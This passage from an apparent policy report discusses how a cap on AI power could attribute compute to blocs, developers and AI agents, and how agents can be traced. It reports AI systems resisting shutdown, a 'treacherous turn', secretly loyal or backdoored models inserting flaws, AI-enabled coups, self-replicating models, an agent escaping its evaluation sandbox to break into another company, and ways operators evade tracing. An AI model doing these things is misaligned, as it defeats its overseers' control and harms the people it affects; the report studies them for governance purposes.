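| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | The effects cancel out |

The first two rows show the extremes for a board of three. With n members, splitting one in two can multiply its Shapley–Shubik power by at most 2n/(n + 1), or divide it by at most (n + 1)/2. The two indices can also disagree about whether a split helps. If one member has 2 votes, four others have 1 each, and a decision requires 5 votes, splitting the 2-vote member lowers its Shapley–Shubik power from 40% to 33% but raises its Banzhaf power from 29% to 33%.

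These calculations treat the two halves as independent. If one principal directs both and always votes them together, the board's decisions are the same as before the split. The principal gains only if the rules favor having more members, for example by dividing profits according to the index or by counting members regardless of their voting weight. The founder condition in Forethought's proposal counts founders this way, so the United States could always meet it if it controlled five of the other eight founders.

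It can be very hard to work out whether an actor would gain power by splitting its votes. Aziz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) shows that it is probably harder still for the Shapley–Shubik index and a version of the Banzhaf index. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because the calculation is manageable when the votes are small whole numbers, and a computer can check every possible group on a board of 20 governments. It is safer to identify the blocs first and calculate the index for them instead of for the names on the register.

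### When forming a bloc pays

A member that takes over another's votes never loses influence by doing so. In a voluntary bloc, the members have to share control of the joint vote. Felsenthal and Machover prove that

member's influence = member's power inside the bloc × bloc's power on the board

Power here means the chance that a vote is decisive if everyone else votes at random. This is the Banzhaf measure before each voter's score is divided by the total, so the scores need not add up to 100%.

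In one example, six members have one vote each and a decision takes four. Each member's vote is decisive 5/16 of the time, or 31%. Three members then agree to settle their position by majority and vote together. The bloc's vote is decisive 7/8 of the time and each member's vote inside it is decisive half the time, so each member's influence rises to 7/16, or 44%. Each outsider's influence falls to 12.5%. If the bloc instead required unanimity, each of its members would have only 22% influence, less than the 31% they had without the bloc.

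Adding up the power the members had before they formed the bloc would have given the wrong answer. The three had 15/16 in total and their bloc has 14/16, which looks like a loss even though each of them gained. The sum can also be too low. Under a unanimity rule, three voters have a power of 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total, but a bloc of all three has a power of 1, as *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) points out.

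The outsiders can respond by forming their own bloc. With two blocs of three, a decision needs both, so each bloc's vote is decisive half the time and each member's influence is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. All six now have less influence than when they voted separately. Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how members gain by forming a bloc but lower the electorate's average power. Kikuchi and Koriyama's *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2019) finds that this pattern holds under quite general conditions.

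The result can be different if one member is already much larger than the rest. Leech and Leech (2005), in *Voting power implications of a unified European representation at the IMF*, found that merging EU countries' IMF votes into a somewhat smaller total could increase the power of individual member countries by creating a second large bloc to balance the United States. The EU bloc and the United States would each have a veto over decisions that need 85% of the votes. A cap that penalised every bloc would discourage this kind of counterweight.

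### What the indices leave out

Neither index accounts for who tends to agree with whom. If the United States and the 33% bloc never voted together in Forethought's project, only the United States and the other founders together could reach two thirds. Each would then have half the power, even without the founder condition. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) makes a similar correction for American presidential elections by excluding unlikely alliances of states. In that analysis, Florida and Pennsylvania have more Banzhaf power than the "red wall" states combined, although the red wall has far more votes than either.

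In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption of random voting against American and European election results and rejected it. Elections in large districts are close less often than the assumption implies, so the standard indices overstate the power of voters there. The study covers mass elections, but there is no reason to expect governments on a board to vote at random either. Felsenthal and Machover defend the indices as a benchmark for when nobody knows the members' future preferences. The indices are therefore useful for checking a voting rule before anyone adopts it, but much less useful for predicting who will get their way.

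Chips and weapons don't work like votes. A country with 52% of the votes wins every majority decision, but a country with 52% of the world's compute doesn't control the other 48%. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) surveys models in which alliances fight or compete for a prize. In the simplest models of this kind, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so 52% of the effort gives a 52% chance. An authority should therefore measure compute by adding it up, and use voting power indices only to work out who directs compute that a board controls.

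### Three ways to charge a bloc

Having identified a bloc, an authority still has to decide whose total to charge with the bloc's compute. Suppose a leader has 16% of the world's compute and two followers have 8% and 4%, for a total of 28% under a 25% cap. The authority could charge the full sum to the leader, or to every member. It could also discount each follower's compute by the strength of its tie to the leader:

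leader's total = own compute + Σ (strength of tie × follower's compute)

A strength of 1 means full control and 0 means none. If the authority rates the first tie at 0.5 and the second at 0.9, the leader's total is 16 + 4 + 3.6 = 23.6%.

| Method | Leader | Larger follower | Smaller follower | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum to the leader | 28% | 8% | 4% | The leader hides its role |
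| Full sum to every member | 28% | 28% | 28% | Members leave the bloc or conceal it |
| Discounted sum | 23.6% | 8% | 4% | The leader loosens its ties, or makes them look looser |

Counting a bloc's compute only against its leader puts the burden on the party that can direct that compute. But followers then have little reason to resist the leader's orders or report them, and the leader can make them give up their chips before it gives up its own. The method also fails when companies collude as equals, because there is no leader to count the compute against.

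Counting the bloc's total toward every member closes that gap and gives each one a reason to watch its partners. But it would be harsh on the smaller follower, which would be over the cap even though it has only 4% of the world's compute and no say in how the other members use theirs.

The discounted sum rewards a leader for giving its followers real independence, even if some tie remains. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the discount. If the authority rates the ties at 0.5, a leader with 10% of the world's compute, whose followers have another 30%, reports 25%. If the leader can give those followers orders, it commands 40%. An authority should therefore count followers' power in full wherever it finds that the leader controls them, and keep discounts for cases where several parties actually share the decisions.

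If a project has a voting board, a natural approach is to count its compute toward each member according to that member's power on the board, but the authority has to measure that power under the voting rule that governs the compute. Suppose Forethought's project ran 40% of the world's compute. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so counting by votes would add about 21 percentage points to its share, which is under a 25% cap if it has little other compute. But the draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include how to divide the compute among different uses, so a simple majority would decide that. The United States could therefore decide it alone, and all 40 points should count toward its share.

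## Decide whose power an AI agent adds to

Suppose a manager at a shipping company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, to book $50 million of freight. The agent finds carriers, negotiates with them and pays them without anyone approving each step. At least four parties have some control over it. The manager is the *user*, who instructs it. The shipping company is the *operator*, which deployed it and gave it access to the company's accounts. The *developer* trained the model inside it and can retrain or withdraw that model. The *host* owns the machines it runs on and can switch them off.

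The manager acts for the company, so the $50 million belongs in the company's total. The host owns its machines, so they already count toward its total, and its ability to switch the agent off is leverage. The developer is harder to deal with than the other three, because it may have similar leverage over millions of agents that work for other people.

### Consent and control

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with the human agents that the law already covers. In American law, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees to do so. Software doesn't agree to anything, and it can't pay for its mistakes. By contrast, a human agent who has permission to spend $100 on a courier but spends $150 may owe the principal the other $50.

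Relying on consent also assumes that whoever gave it will still exist afterwards. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines legal rules that AI agents drafted in 40 sessions, 35 of which produced rules about consent. Some clauses would require an agent's consent before anyone returned it to an earlier version, split it in two or rewrote its values. No clause addressed whether that consent would bind the resulting version.

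A power cap can count an AI agent toward someone's power without the agent's consent, just as it can count chips toward their owner's. The cap can still borrow the idea of control from agency law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review, describes a proposal to identify an AI agent's principal by how involved a person is, whether they supervise the agent and whether they can control its actions directly. The review also notes that this line of work relies heavily on common law, the tradition of England and its former colonies. That is a drawback for a treaty that China, France and Saudi Arabia would also have to apply.

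So far, courts have looked for a person or company to hold responsible for what software does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system yet has legal personhood. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), an American court allowed a claim that treated the company selling AI screening tools, rather than the software, as an employer's agent.

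Like the rules on state responsibility, these cases concern who is responsible for harm, not who holds power. Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's statement even though it hadn't directed the chatbot to make it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing its models without adequate safeguards. A developer can be liable for an agent because the developer failed to control it.

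It is also harder to decide who controls an AI agent than who controls a human employee, because several parties can instruct the agent at once. Riedl and Desai discuss the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, which rank the platform's instructions first, then those of the business building on the model, then the user's. Users may never see the instructions that outrank their own.

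In one of their examples, a shopper wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. But the company has only steered the purchase, costing the shopper an extra $25. The shopper's budget should count toward the company's total only if the company could also have spent the money on something for itself.

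### Why nobody can count agents by the head

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap models to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls because one of these AIs has used a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that approved the connection.

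It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. The authors describe several reasons why such questions are hard:

- Models from different companies can work together closely enough to behave as one.
- An agent may keep going while its developer replaces the model, the instructions and the memory, until nothing of the original is left.
- A copy may include only the model, or also its instructions and everything it has learned on the job.
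- Some agents last for seconds and others for years.
- Outsiders have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

A cap on the number of agents would therefore be almost useless, because an operator could meet it without giving up any power, either by having one agent do the work of ten in sequence or by merging ten agents into one.

### Thin and thick identity

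Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. *Thin identity* ties each action of an AI system to a human who is accountable for it, much as banks must identify their customers. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into separate agents, each with stable, coherent goals.

They argue that thin identity isn't enough, because people use agents to avoid supervising every step. They also want the law to be able to penalize AI agents themselves by taking away resources the agents need, which works only if the penalty reaches the right agent. The law can already punish both a shop worker who commits a murder and the worker's employer, and the worker is usually better placed than the employer to prevent it.

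Their illustration is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one, or they will shift blame and money between themselves. The same reasoning applies to a cap, because two agents that share a goal and each hold 15% of the world's compute may act as a single holder of 30%.

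Whether copies of a model share goals in this way is an open question. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. This may mean that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves. The evidence is weak because it depends on how the models responded to a change in wording.

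A power cap limits people, companies and states, so it needs thin identity first. Thick identity matters when no human is really in charge, or when agents that work for different people share an aim.

### Companies run by AI

The paper's solution to both problems is the *A-corp* (short for "algorithmic corporation"), a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record.

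An AI manager holds a secret digital key and can give other AI systems limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything done with the key or these permissions is legally an act of the A-corp, which can't escape liability by blaming an agent. The owners normally risk only what they have invested, though courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud. The authors expect the law will eventually have to require AI agents to act through A-corps when dealing with the public, because people with something to hide would not use A-corps voluntarily.

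This ties actions to human owners, which solves the problem of thin identity. The argument for thick identity rests on the "resource constraint thesis", which says that an agent needs money and above all compute to pursue any goal. A manager that shares its key with an AI system that has other goals may lose the A-corp's assets. So managers have a reason to share full control only with systems whose goals match theirs, and A-corps that choose badly will tend to run out of money. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent with coherent goals, even if nobody knows how many AI systems are inside.

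The thesis is plausible but untested, and it depends on competition being harsh enough to remove badly run A-corps before they do much damage. It also explains only why each A-corp would become internally coherent. Two A-corps run by copies of the same model might pursue the same goals and have no reason to compete. The authors expect registration and funding costs to discourage agents from setting up an A-corp for every copy, but an owner who wanted ten A-corps could easily pay these costs.

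Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that they treat software as if it had desires and fears. They reply that they make assumptions only about behaviour, namely that agents act to bring about results and change course when the drawbacks of an action change.

Another is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough not to. An A-corp might supply the resources it was waiting for. The authors respond that those resources would be visible and could be legally seized, that having a lawful way to build up assets makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would help stop a rogue. The last reply is weak if most A-corps run on one or two models, since they could all have the same hidden goal.

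The remaining objection is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy and leave humans with little power. The paper replies that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, possibly a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, require developers to train models in varied ways, or make an A-corp's permitted size depend on its record of trustworthiness. Such a size limit is a power cap, so it would need an attribution rule to stop owners from getting around it by splitting their A-corps.

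A cap on one actor's share of power is simple to apply in the ordinary case, where humans own the A-corps. If one person owns 60% of each of ten A-corps, and each has 3% of the world's compute, the full 30% should count toward that person. This holds even if AI managers make the daily decisions, just as it would if a majority shareholder left them to a chief executive. The authors note that an owner might take the A-corp's assets out as dividends and close it down.

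If 10,000 people each own 0.01% of an A-corp, then under the ownership test, nobody controls it, even though its AI manager directs everything. The cap should then apply to the A-corp as an actor in its own right, because a rule that covered only humans, states and ordinary companies would leave it with no limit. If one AI manager held the keys to several such A-corps, the authority should add their power together.

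### Counting what agents command

An authority can avoid most of the trouble with counting agents by counting the resources those agents control instead. The figures for the two companies below are invented.

| What is counted | Company A | Company B | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Compute they run on, in H100-equivalents | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Money they can spend | $2 million | $4 billion | 0.05% |

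An advantage of measuring agents by compute is that splitting or merging them doesn't change the operator's total. Ten copies of an agent on one chip have no more computing capacity between them than the original had. The authority may also have most of the figures already, because the chips count toward whoever owns or uses them. An agent that runs on its operator's machines therefore adds nothing further to the operator's compute.

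Measuring compute can understate an agent's power, because a few chips can direct a great deal of other property. An agent that trades a $4 billion portfolio may need very little computing capacity. Measuring the money an agent controls would account for that one, but would miss an agent that has no budget and holds the passwords to a power grid. Arbel and colleagues also include licences and permissions among the resources an agent needs, and these have no obvious common unit with chips or dollars.

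The choice should depend on what the cap limits. Under a cap on compute, the $4 billion need not count until the agent buys or rents chips with it, but any data centre the agent can run must count, even if the agent itself needs only one chip. Under a cap on financial assets, the $4 billion would count and the data centre would not. In both cases, the agent adds to its principal's total only what the principal did not already control. The shipping company's agent spends the company's own money, so it adds nothing. If the company also persuaded its customers to let the agent spend $20 million of their money as the company chose, that $20 million would be added to the company's total.

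### Hidden loyalty

These rules assume that an agent works for the party that appears to direct it. But developers, or people who tamper with their work, might train it to secretly serve someone else. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper, lists "sophisticated secret loyalties" as one of three ways to subvert a model, along with ideological bias and simpler backdoors. One of its examples is a model that recognises when it is working on US government software and inserts subtle flaws.

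Research on AI-enabled coups explains why this could matter so much. Someone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems take over their work, whether those systems refuse depends on how developers trained them. A head of government or a few people at a leading developer could make the AI secretly loyal to themselves, and the armed forces might then adopt the systems without knowing this. The systems would appear to follow the normal chain of command until those people used them to seize power.

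For the purposes of a cap, an army that deploys an AI system secretly loyal to someone else is that person's unwitting nominee. Suppose the head of an AI company controls 21% of the world's compute. A defence ministry has another 6%, but the agents that run its machines are secretly loyal to the company's head, who therefore commands 27% and is over a 25% cap despite an official figure of 21%. The 6% should also count toward the ministry's share, because the ministry owns the machines and uses them every day.

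The extra compute should count toward whoever the agent's loyalty serves. That may not be the developer, because a single employee or a foreign intelligence service could have planted the loyalty. The loyalty should count from the day it exists, even if it stays dormant until a particular signal, just as an option to buy a company counts before anyone exercises it.

A hidden loyalty is much harder to find than to count. According to *AI Integrity*, sabotage that makes a model perform worse is relatively easy to detect with benchmarks and monitoring. A secretly loyal model could do very well on both. *AI Integrity* urges the US government to develop its own ability to evaluate models, with dedicated staff. Until evaluators can test for hidden loyalties reliably, some will go uncounted, because an authority shouldn't add compute to anyone's total on suspicion alone. If it did, every government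 could accuse its rivals' developers.

### The redirection test

One response would be to count every agent toward its developer, whether or not anyone finds a hidden loyalty. The main objection is that this would put any popular developer over the cap. Suppose a developer uses 7% of the world's compute itself, and its agents use another 30% for customers, on machines the customers own or rent from other companies. Its total would be 37%, although it may have no way to reach many of those agents, and it could comply only by turning customers away. A developer that let anyone download its model for free could be over the cap even if it had no customers it could give orders to.

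A narrower rule would count only agents that the developer could redirect against the user's wishes. To *redirect* an agent means to make it serve the developer's own ends with the machines, money or access that the user gave it, before the user can stop it. The table divides the 37%.

| Who runs the agents, and how | Share of world compute | Can the developer redirect them? | Counted toward the developer |
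|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, for its own work | 7% | Already its own | 7% |
| Customers, from downloaded copies | 12% | No | 0% |
| Customers, with updates only when they approve them | 10% | Not without their approval | 0% |
| Customers, with automatic updates and full access to their machines | 8% | Yes | 8% |
| Total | 37% | | 15% |

If all the customers accepted automatic updates and gave the agents full access, the narrower rule would also give 37%. That would be the right answer, because the developer could use one update to make all those machines serve its own purposes. The developer could lower its total without losing customers by letting them decide when to update.

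The test should depend on what the developer is technically able to do, because a company that planned to seize its customers' machines would not be deterred by a contract clause forbidding it. Customer approval is also a weak safeguard if customers click "accept" without checking, and most can't inspect a model for hidden loyalties. The authority should look for real obstacles, such as an independent test of each update or a delay long enough for customers to cut off the agent's access.

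Slower updates delay repairs to dangerous faults, but the developer can still keep the means to stop the agent. Stopping an agent doesn't redirect it, so that ability belongs under the separate limit on leverage, not in the developer's main total. Developers would then have no reason to remove an emergency switch just to lower that total.

The same test works for operators. If a company deploys an assistant to manage other people's savings and could make it spend them however the company liked, those savings should count toward the company's total. If the company can only influence which of several suitable funds the assistant picks, it is in the same position as the company in the $450 purchase.

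### Agents that no one directs

Some agents may have no one left who could redirect them, perhaps because their user has died, or because the company that deployed them has closed while the bills are still being paid from an old account. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, with no central point where anyone could shut them down.

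If someone can still direct the agents but doesn't, the authority should count the agents' resources toward that person. If nobody can, counting them toward the developer would again confuse blame with power, because the developer may owe compensation but can't use those resources. The authority should instead record the agents as a separate actor. If several groups of agents appear to pursue the same goal, it should treat them as one actor.

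A cap on shares of compute would do little about agents on household devices. If each device had a thousandth of an H100's computing speed, a million of them would equal 1,000 H100s, or 0.005% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Reaching 25% would take five billion devices. Such agents might do serious harm long before that, so stopping them is a job for computer security. A-corps wouldn't help much either. Arbel and colleagues expect an escaped model without an A-corp to have trouble buying compute, but a model that takes over other people's devices doesn't need to buy any.

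A rule for undirected agents also has to cover people who give up control on purpose. A company near the cap could release agents with orders to acquire chips and keep them from its rivals, then destroy its own means of recalling the agents. Nobody could give the agents new orders, but they would still be carrying out the company's old ones. The chips they acquire should count toward the company for as long as the agents follow those orders.

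## Trace AI agents to the people or firms behind them

Before an authority can add an AI agent's resources to anyone's total, it has to find out whose agent it is. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was evaluating it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack, contained it and began reconstructing what the agent had done, but had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

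### Where the evidence is

Several parties each hold part of the evidence about who is behind an agent. The service an agent acts on can see what the agent does there, which accounts it uses and where its network traffic comes from. The model provider can see the text going in and out, when it was sent and the customer's account, but not the agent's actions elsewhere. The operator has the agent's code, instructions and tools. A cloud company knows who rents the machine the agent runs on, and a bank knows who pays the model provider's bill, though the named payer may be a front company.

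*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, separates the question of which agent caused an outcome (*causal attribution*) from the question of who authorised that agent (*principal attribution*). The causal question may have no answer if the harm came from many agents each doing something reasonable. A power cap mostly needs principal attribution, because an authority can add a thousand agents to their company's total without knowing which of them made a mistake.

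When an organisation can't tell which of its people an agent acted for, the reason is usually mundane. Several people's agents may share a login, or one agent may work for several people with no record of who requested each task. Reid and colleagues think existing standards can fix these problems. Tracing an agent to the person behind it is harder when a chain of agents crosses from one company to another.

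### One delegation chain

Suppose the shipping manager with $50 million of freight to book gives the job to a main agent. The main agent creates sub-agents that run on a second company's model, and one of them uses an outside firm's booking tool to pay a carrier. To trace the payment back to the manager, investigators need a record of every handoff.

| Link | What the record must contain | Who holds it |
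|---|---|---|
| Manager to main agent | The manager's identity and employer, the task, the spending limit and its expiry date | Shipping company |
| Main agent to first model | Account, session and time | First model provider |
| Main agent to sub-agent | Both agents' identifiers, the task, the sub-agent's own limit and a reference to the original task | Shipping company |
| Sub-agent to second model | Account, session and time | Second model provider |
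| Sub-agent to carrier | The tool, the amount, the result and proof of who authorised the payment | Tool's owner and carrier |

Published guidance covers most of these fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome whenever one agent hands work to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for unique agent identifiers and for credentials that cover only stated tasks, expire, and can't be transferred between agents. It also asks organisations to decide what happens to an agent's credentials when the agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorised it.

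The third link is easy to lose. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the log shows that one agent requested sensitive data, but not that another agent had given it the task. It proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. That fraction falls as chains get longer. If each link has an independent 95% chance of being recorded, a five-link chain is complete only 77% of the time.

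In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes attaching the whole chain of delegation to every action. Each entry lists the original principal, every agent in between, which agent chose the action, which one carried it out, the tool used, the agent's authority, and the rules the system checked. The entries form a tree, so a sub-agent's record stays attached to the task that created it. Without this, the log of a long chain can show which agent took each action but not whom it was for. Authority cannot grow as it passes down the chain. If the manager may spend $50 million, the main agent may spend $5 million per booking, and the sub-agent is assigned a limit of $20 million, the sub-agent can still spend only $5 million.

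Besanson tested the design on 50 simulated runs of 1,000 purchase orders each, and an automatic checker found a chain attached to every action. But the task involved a single agent, so the test provides little evidence about long chains. Besanson leaves open how to handle agents from outside the organisation, and what to do if an attacker can lengthen the chain at will.

The records also depend on the honesty of the companies that keep them. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no protocol can yet prove cryptographically which person authorised an action three or four steps down a chain of delegation. It cites a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents.

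### Searching the model provider's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* describes a protocol for tracing an agent without its operator's cooperation. An authorised investigator places distinctive content, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The investigator then asks model providers to search the sessions active around that time. Each provider returns a ranked list of matching sessions, or acts on the accounts itself.

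The simplest canary is a made-up reference code in a message. The researchers recovered every code they put into a conversation. But an operator who wants to hide can run software that rewrites all incoming text before the model sees it. For such cases, the researchers combine ordinary features, such as a caller's mood, the topic and a habit of speech. The investigator secretly picks five features from a longer list, and the provider looks for sessions with at least three or four of them.

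| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible features and changes any that appear. This defeated the five-feature search in most conversations, but the provider still found 84.7% of them with a nine-feature search. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers the agent might have needed.

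Even a 1.5% error rate would flag about 150 innocent conversations alongside the right one if 10,000 were active at the time. A stricter setting lowers the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. Repeating the test at the original setting with new features would leave two or three innocent matches if the errors were independent. The investigator would have to reach the agent again to do this. Chocron and colleagues intend the list of matches as a starting point for human review.

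The results may also somewhat overstate how well the detector works. The conversations were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material to analyze.

### Registering agents in advance

Blycha and colleagues propose identifying agents before anything goes wrong. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry ties every agent to an identified person or company. The public can look up the agent, but the registrar discloses the name of the person or company only as the law provides. Before each act, a program called a *legal interlock* checks the agent's written authority and any laws cited in it, then allows the act, blocks it or passes it to a human. When agents from two organisations deal with each other, each side signs a record of the rules it applied, and the system compares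 the two records.

A copy of an agent gets its own entry under the agent that made it, with no more authority than the original had. This would help enforce a power cap, because an operator couldn't make a thousand copies look like unrelated agents.

There are no test results yet, although a simulation is under way. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits fall mainly on registered agents and grow as more participants register. Banks and other firms could encourage registration by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. But this would put little pressure on an operator whose agents do research on its own chips and never need to deal with anyone else.

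### What defeats tracing

When someone downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine, no provider has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their protocol, and Reid and colleagues note that nobody is in a position to issue them identities. This gap is serious for investigations of cyberattacks, which may need only a few chips. It matters less for a cap on compute, because a private cluster large enough to affect anyone's share should appear in records of chip sales and ownership.

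When someone runs an agent from a stolen account, the provider's log leads to the victim. According to Blycha and colleagues, California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that agents got into other companies' systems partly through impersonation and stolen credentials. AULA ties each credential to one registered system, so stealing the credential shouldn't be enough to use it. But its designers have not yet worked out a full threat model, and they list forged or suppressed records among the dangers that model must cover.

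Resold access causes a similar problem without any theft. If a firm buys access to a model in bulk and resells it, the developer's log may show only the reseller's account. Tracing an agent further then requires the reseller to keep customer records and take part in searches, and its customers may be resellers too.

Tracing agents across borders may be the hardest part. Reid and colleagues point out that no body has the standing to issue identities to agents everywhere. They compare the problem to website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents. Under AULA, each country would have its own registry and disclosure laws. A government close to a cap on its own power would then control the records that could show it had exceeded the cap, so a treaty would need to give foreign inspectors access to them.

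### From one act to a total

An investigator can trace one harmful act by following a single chain of records from the agent to the person or firm behind it, but an authority applying a cap needs totals for every large actor. A missing record lowers an actor's total without anyone noticing. Records are also unlikely to go missing at random, since the actors closest to the cap have the most reason to hide or destroy them.

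The canary protocol can't produce such totals. Investigators would have to put marked content in front of every agent, and a search that wrongly matched 1.5% of a million sessions would add 15,000 of them to the wrong total. Logs of actions leave out agents that haven't done anything yet, such as an idle agent that can take over a data centre. A registry like AULA's would include that agent.

Most tracing records also lack quantities. Besanson's entries show who authorised an action and which tool carried it out, but not how much compute the agent used or controlled. If the shipping company's sub-agents used 300 chips and three companies' logs each included them, adding the logs would give 900. The reference back to the original task lets an authority recognise the three entries as the same work.

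An authority wouldn't need to identify the principal behind every agent. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per known person. If every agent used a hundredth of an H100, together they would use 15,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 0.1% of the world total, so a cap on compute could ignore nearly everyone on the site.

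Reid and colleagues describe detecting concentrated capability across a whole population of agents as an unsolved problem, because in open environments no single platform connects all the agents and can monitor them. An authority can partly track concentrated compute through bills, since cloud companies and model providers already record how much each customer buys. If these companies checked who their large customers were and used a common identifier for each one, the authority could add up a customer's purchases across companies. Bills don't show who could redirect an agent, so the authority would still have to inspect how the largest developers deliver updates.

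### The cost to privacy

The canary protocol depends on providers keeping the text sent to their models, linked to customer accounts, at least temporarily. That text may include medical questions, business plans and private messages. Chocron and colleagues would have the provider run the search, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated sessions, and ordinary users wouldn't have to identify themselves in advance. Their proposal would also limit requests to authorised parties, log every request, and require review before anyone acts on a match.

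Those safeguards depend on who does the authorising. A government could put a marked article on a banned news site, then ask providers which customers' agents had read it. The search would work as well against those customers as it does against a fraudster. A registry that hides names from the public carries a similar risk, because the registrar can still see them and a government may be able to force it to disclose them.

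To count compute, an authority needs to know who a large customer is and how much compute it uses, but not what anyone typed. Providers could therefore store usage totals separately from conversation logs. They could keep the totals for years and report them routinely, while deleting the logs after a short time and searching them only for a particular case. Using the logs for the count would require keeping them much longer and letting more people see them, and the authority would still lack most of the quantities it needed.

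The difficult case is a large actor that poses as many small ones. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing each person only one basic credential, from which all their agents' identities would derive. This would reveal the large actor, but it could also end anonymous use of AI agents for everyone, including people with good reason to fear their government. A cap on compute probably doesn't require such a credential. An actor hiding 1% of the world's compute in accounts of ten H100s each would need 20,000 accounts, and providers could look for shared payment details or similar behaviour among them before asking ordinary users for identification.

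## Set thresholds, presumptions and the burden of proof

Ownership records, contracts and agent logs seldom prove who directs a company, so an authority needs a rule for deciding on incomplete evidence. A *bright line* decides the question by one simple fact, such as whether an owner holds half the shares. It is easy to apply and companies know in advance whether they meet it, but an owner can avoid it by holding 49.9%. An *open standard*, such as "real influence", lets the authority weigh everything it knows. It is harder to avoid, but decisions take longer and are difficult to predict.

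American sanctions policy has recently moved from a fixed ownership threshold toward case-by-case judgment. In 2022 the Treasury froze Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust linked to the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov, although Kerimov did not own the 50% that its published rule required. In March 2026 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2026), issued factors for judging whether a sanctioned person has really given up an asset. Warning signs, none of them decisive alone, include a sale to a relative, a buyer without relevant experience, and a transfer close to the date of the sanctions.

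The law firm Davis Polk objects that honest owners also sell around that date, and that OFAC gives no example of how to clear up a warning sign. The 50% rule alone would have missed the trust, but under the broader test OFAC penalised firms that had dealt with the trust on legal advice based on that rule. A power cap could avoid this unfairness by using a broad test to correct an actor's total from then on, without fining anyone who had relied on the old figure.

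### Bunching below the line

Companies must notify the American antitrust agencies before completing a merger above a threshold value. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below that threshold. According to their 2021 summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the excess moved each year as the threshold changed, and it did not appear among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt. Buyers in deals just below the threshold paid lower premiums, more often kept the target's chief executive, and made more use of "earn-outs", later payments that depend on performance and leave room for judgement about a deal's value.

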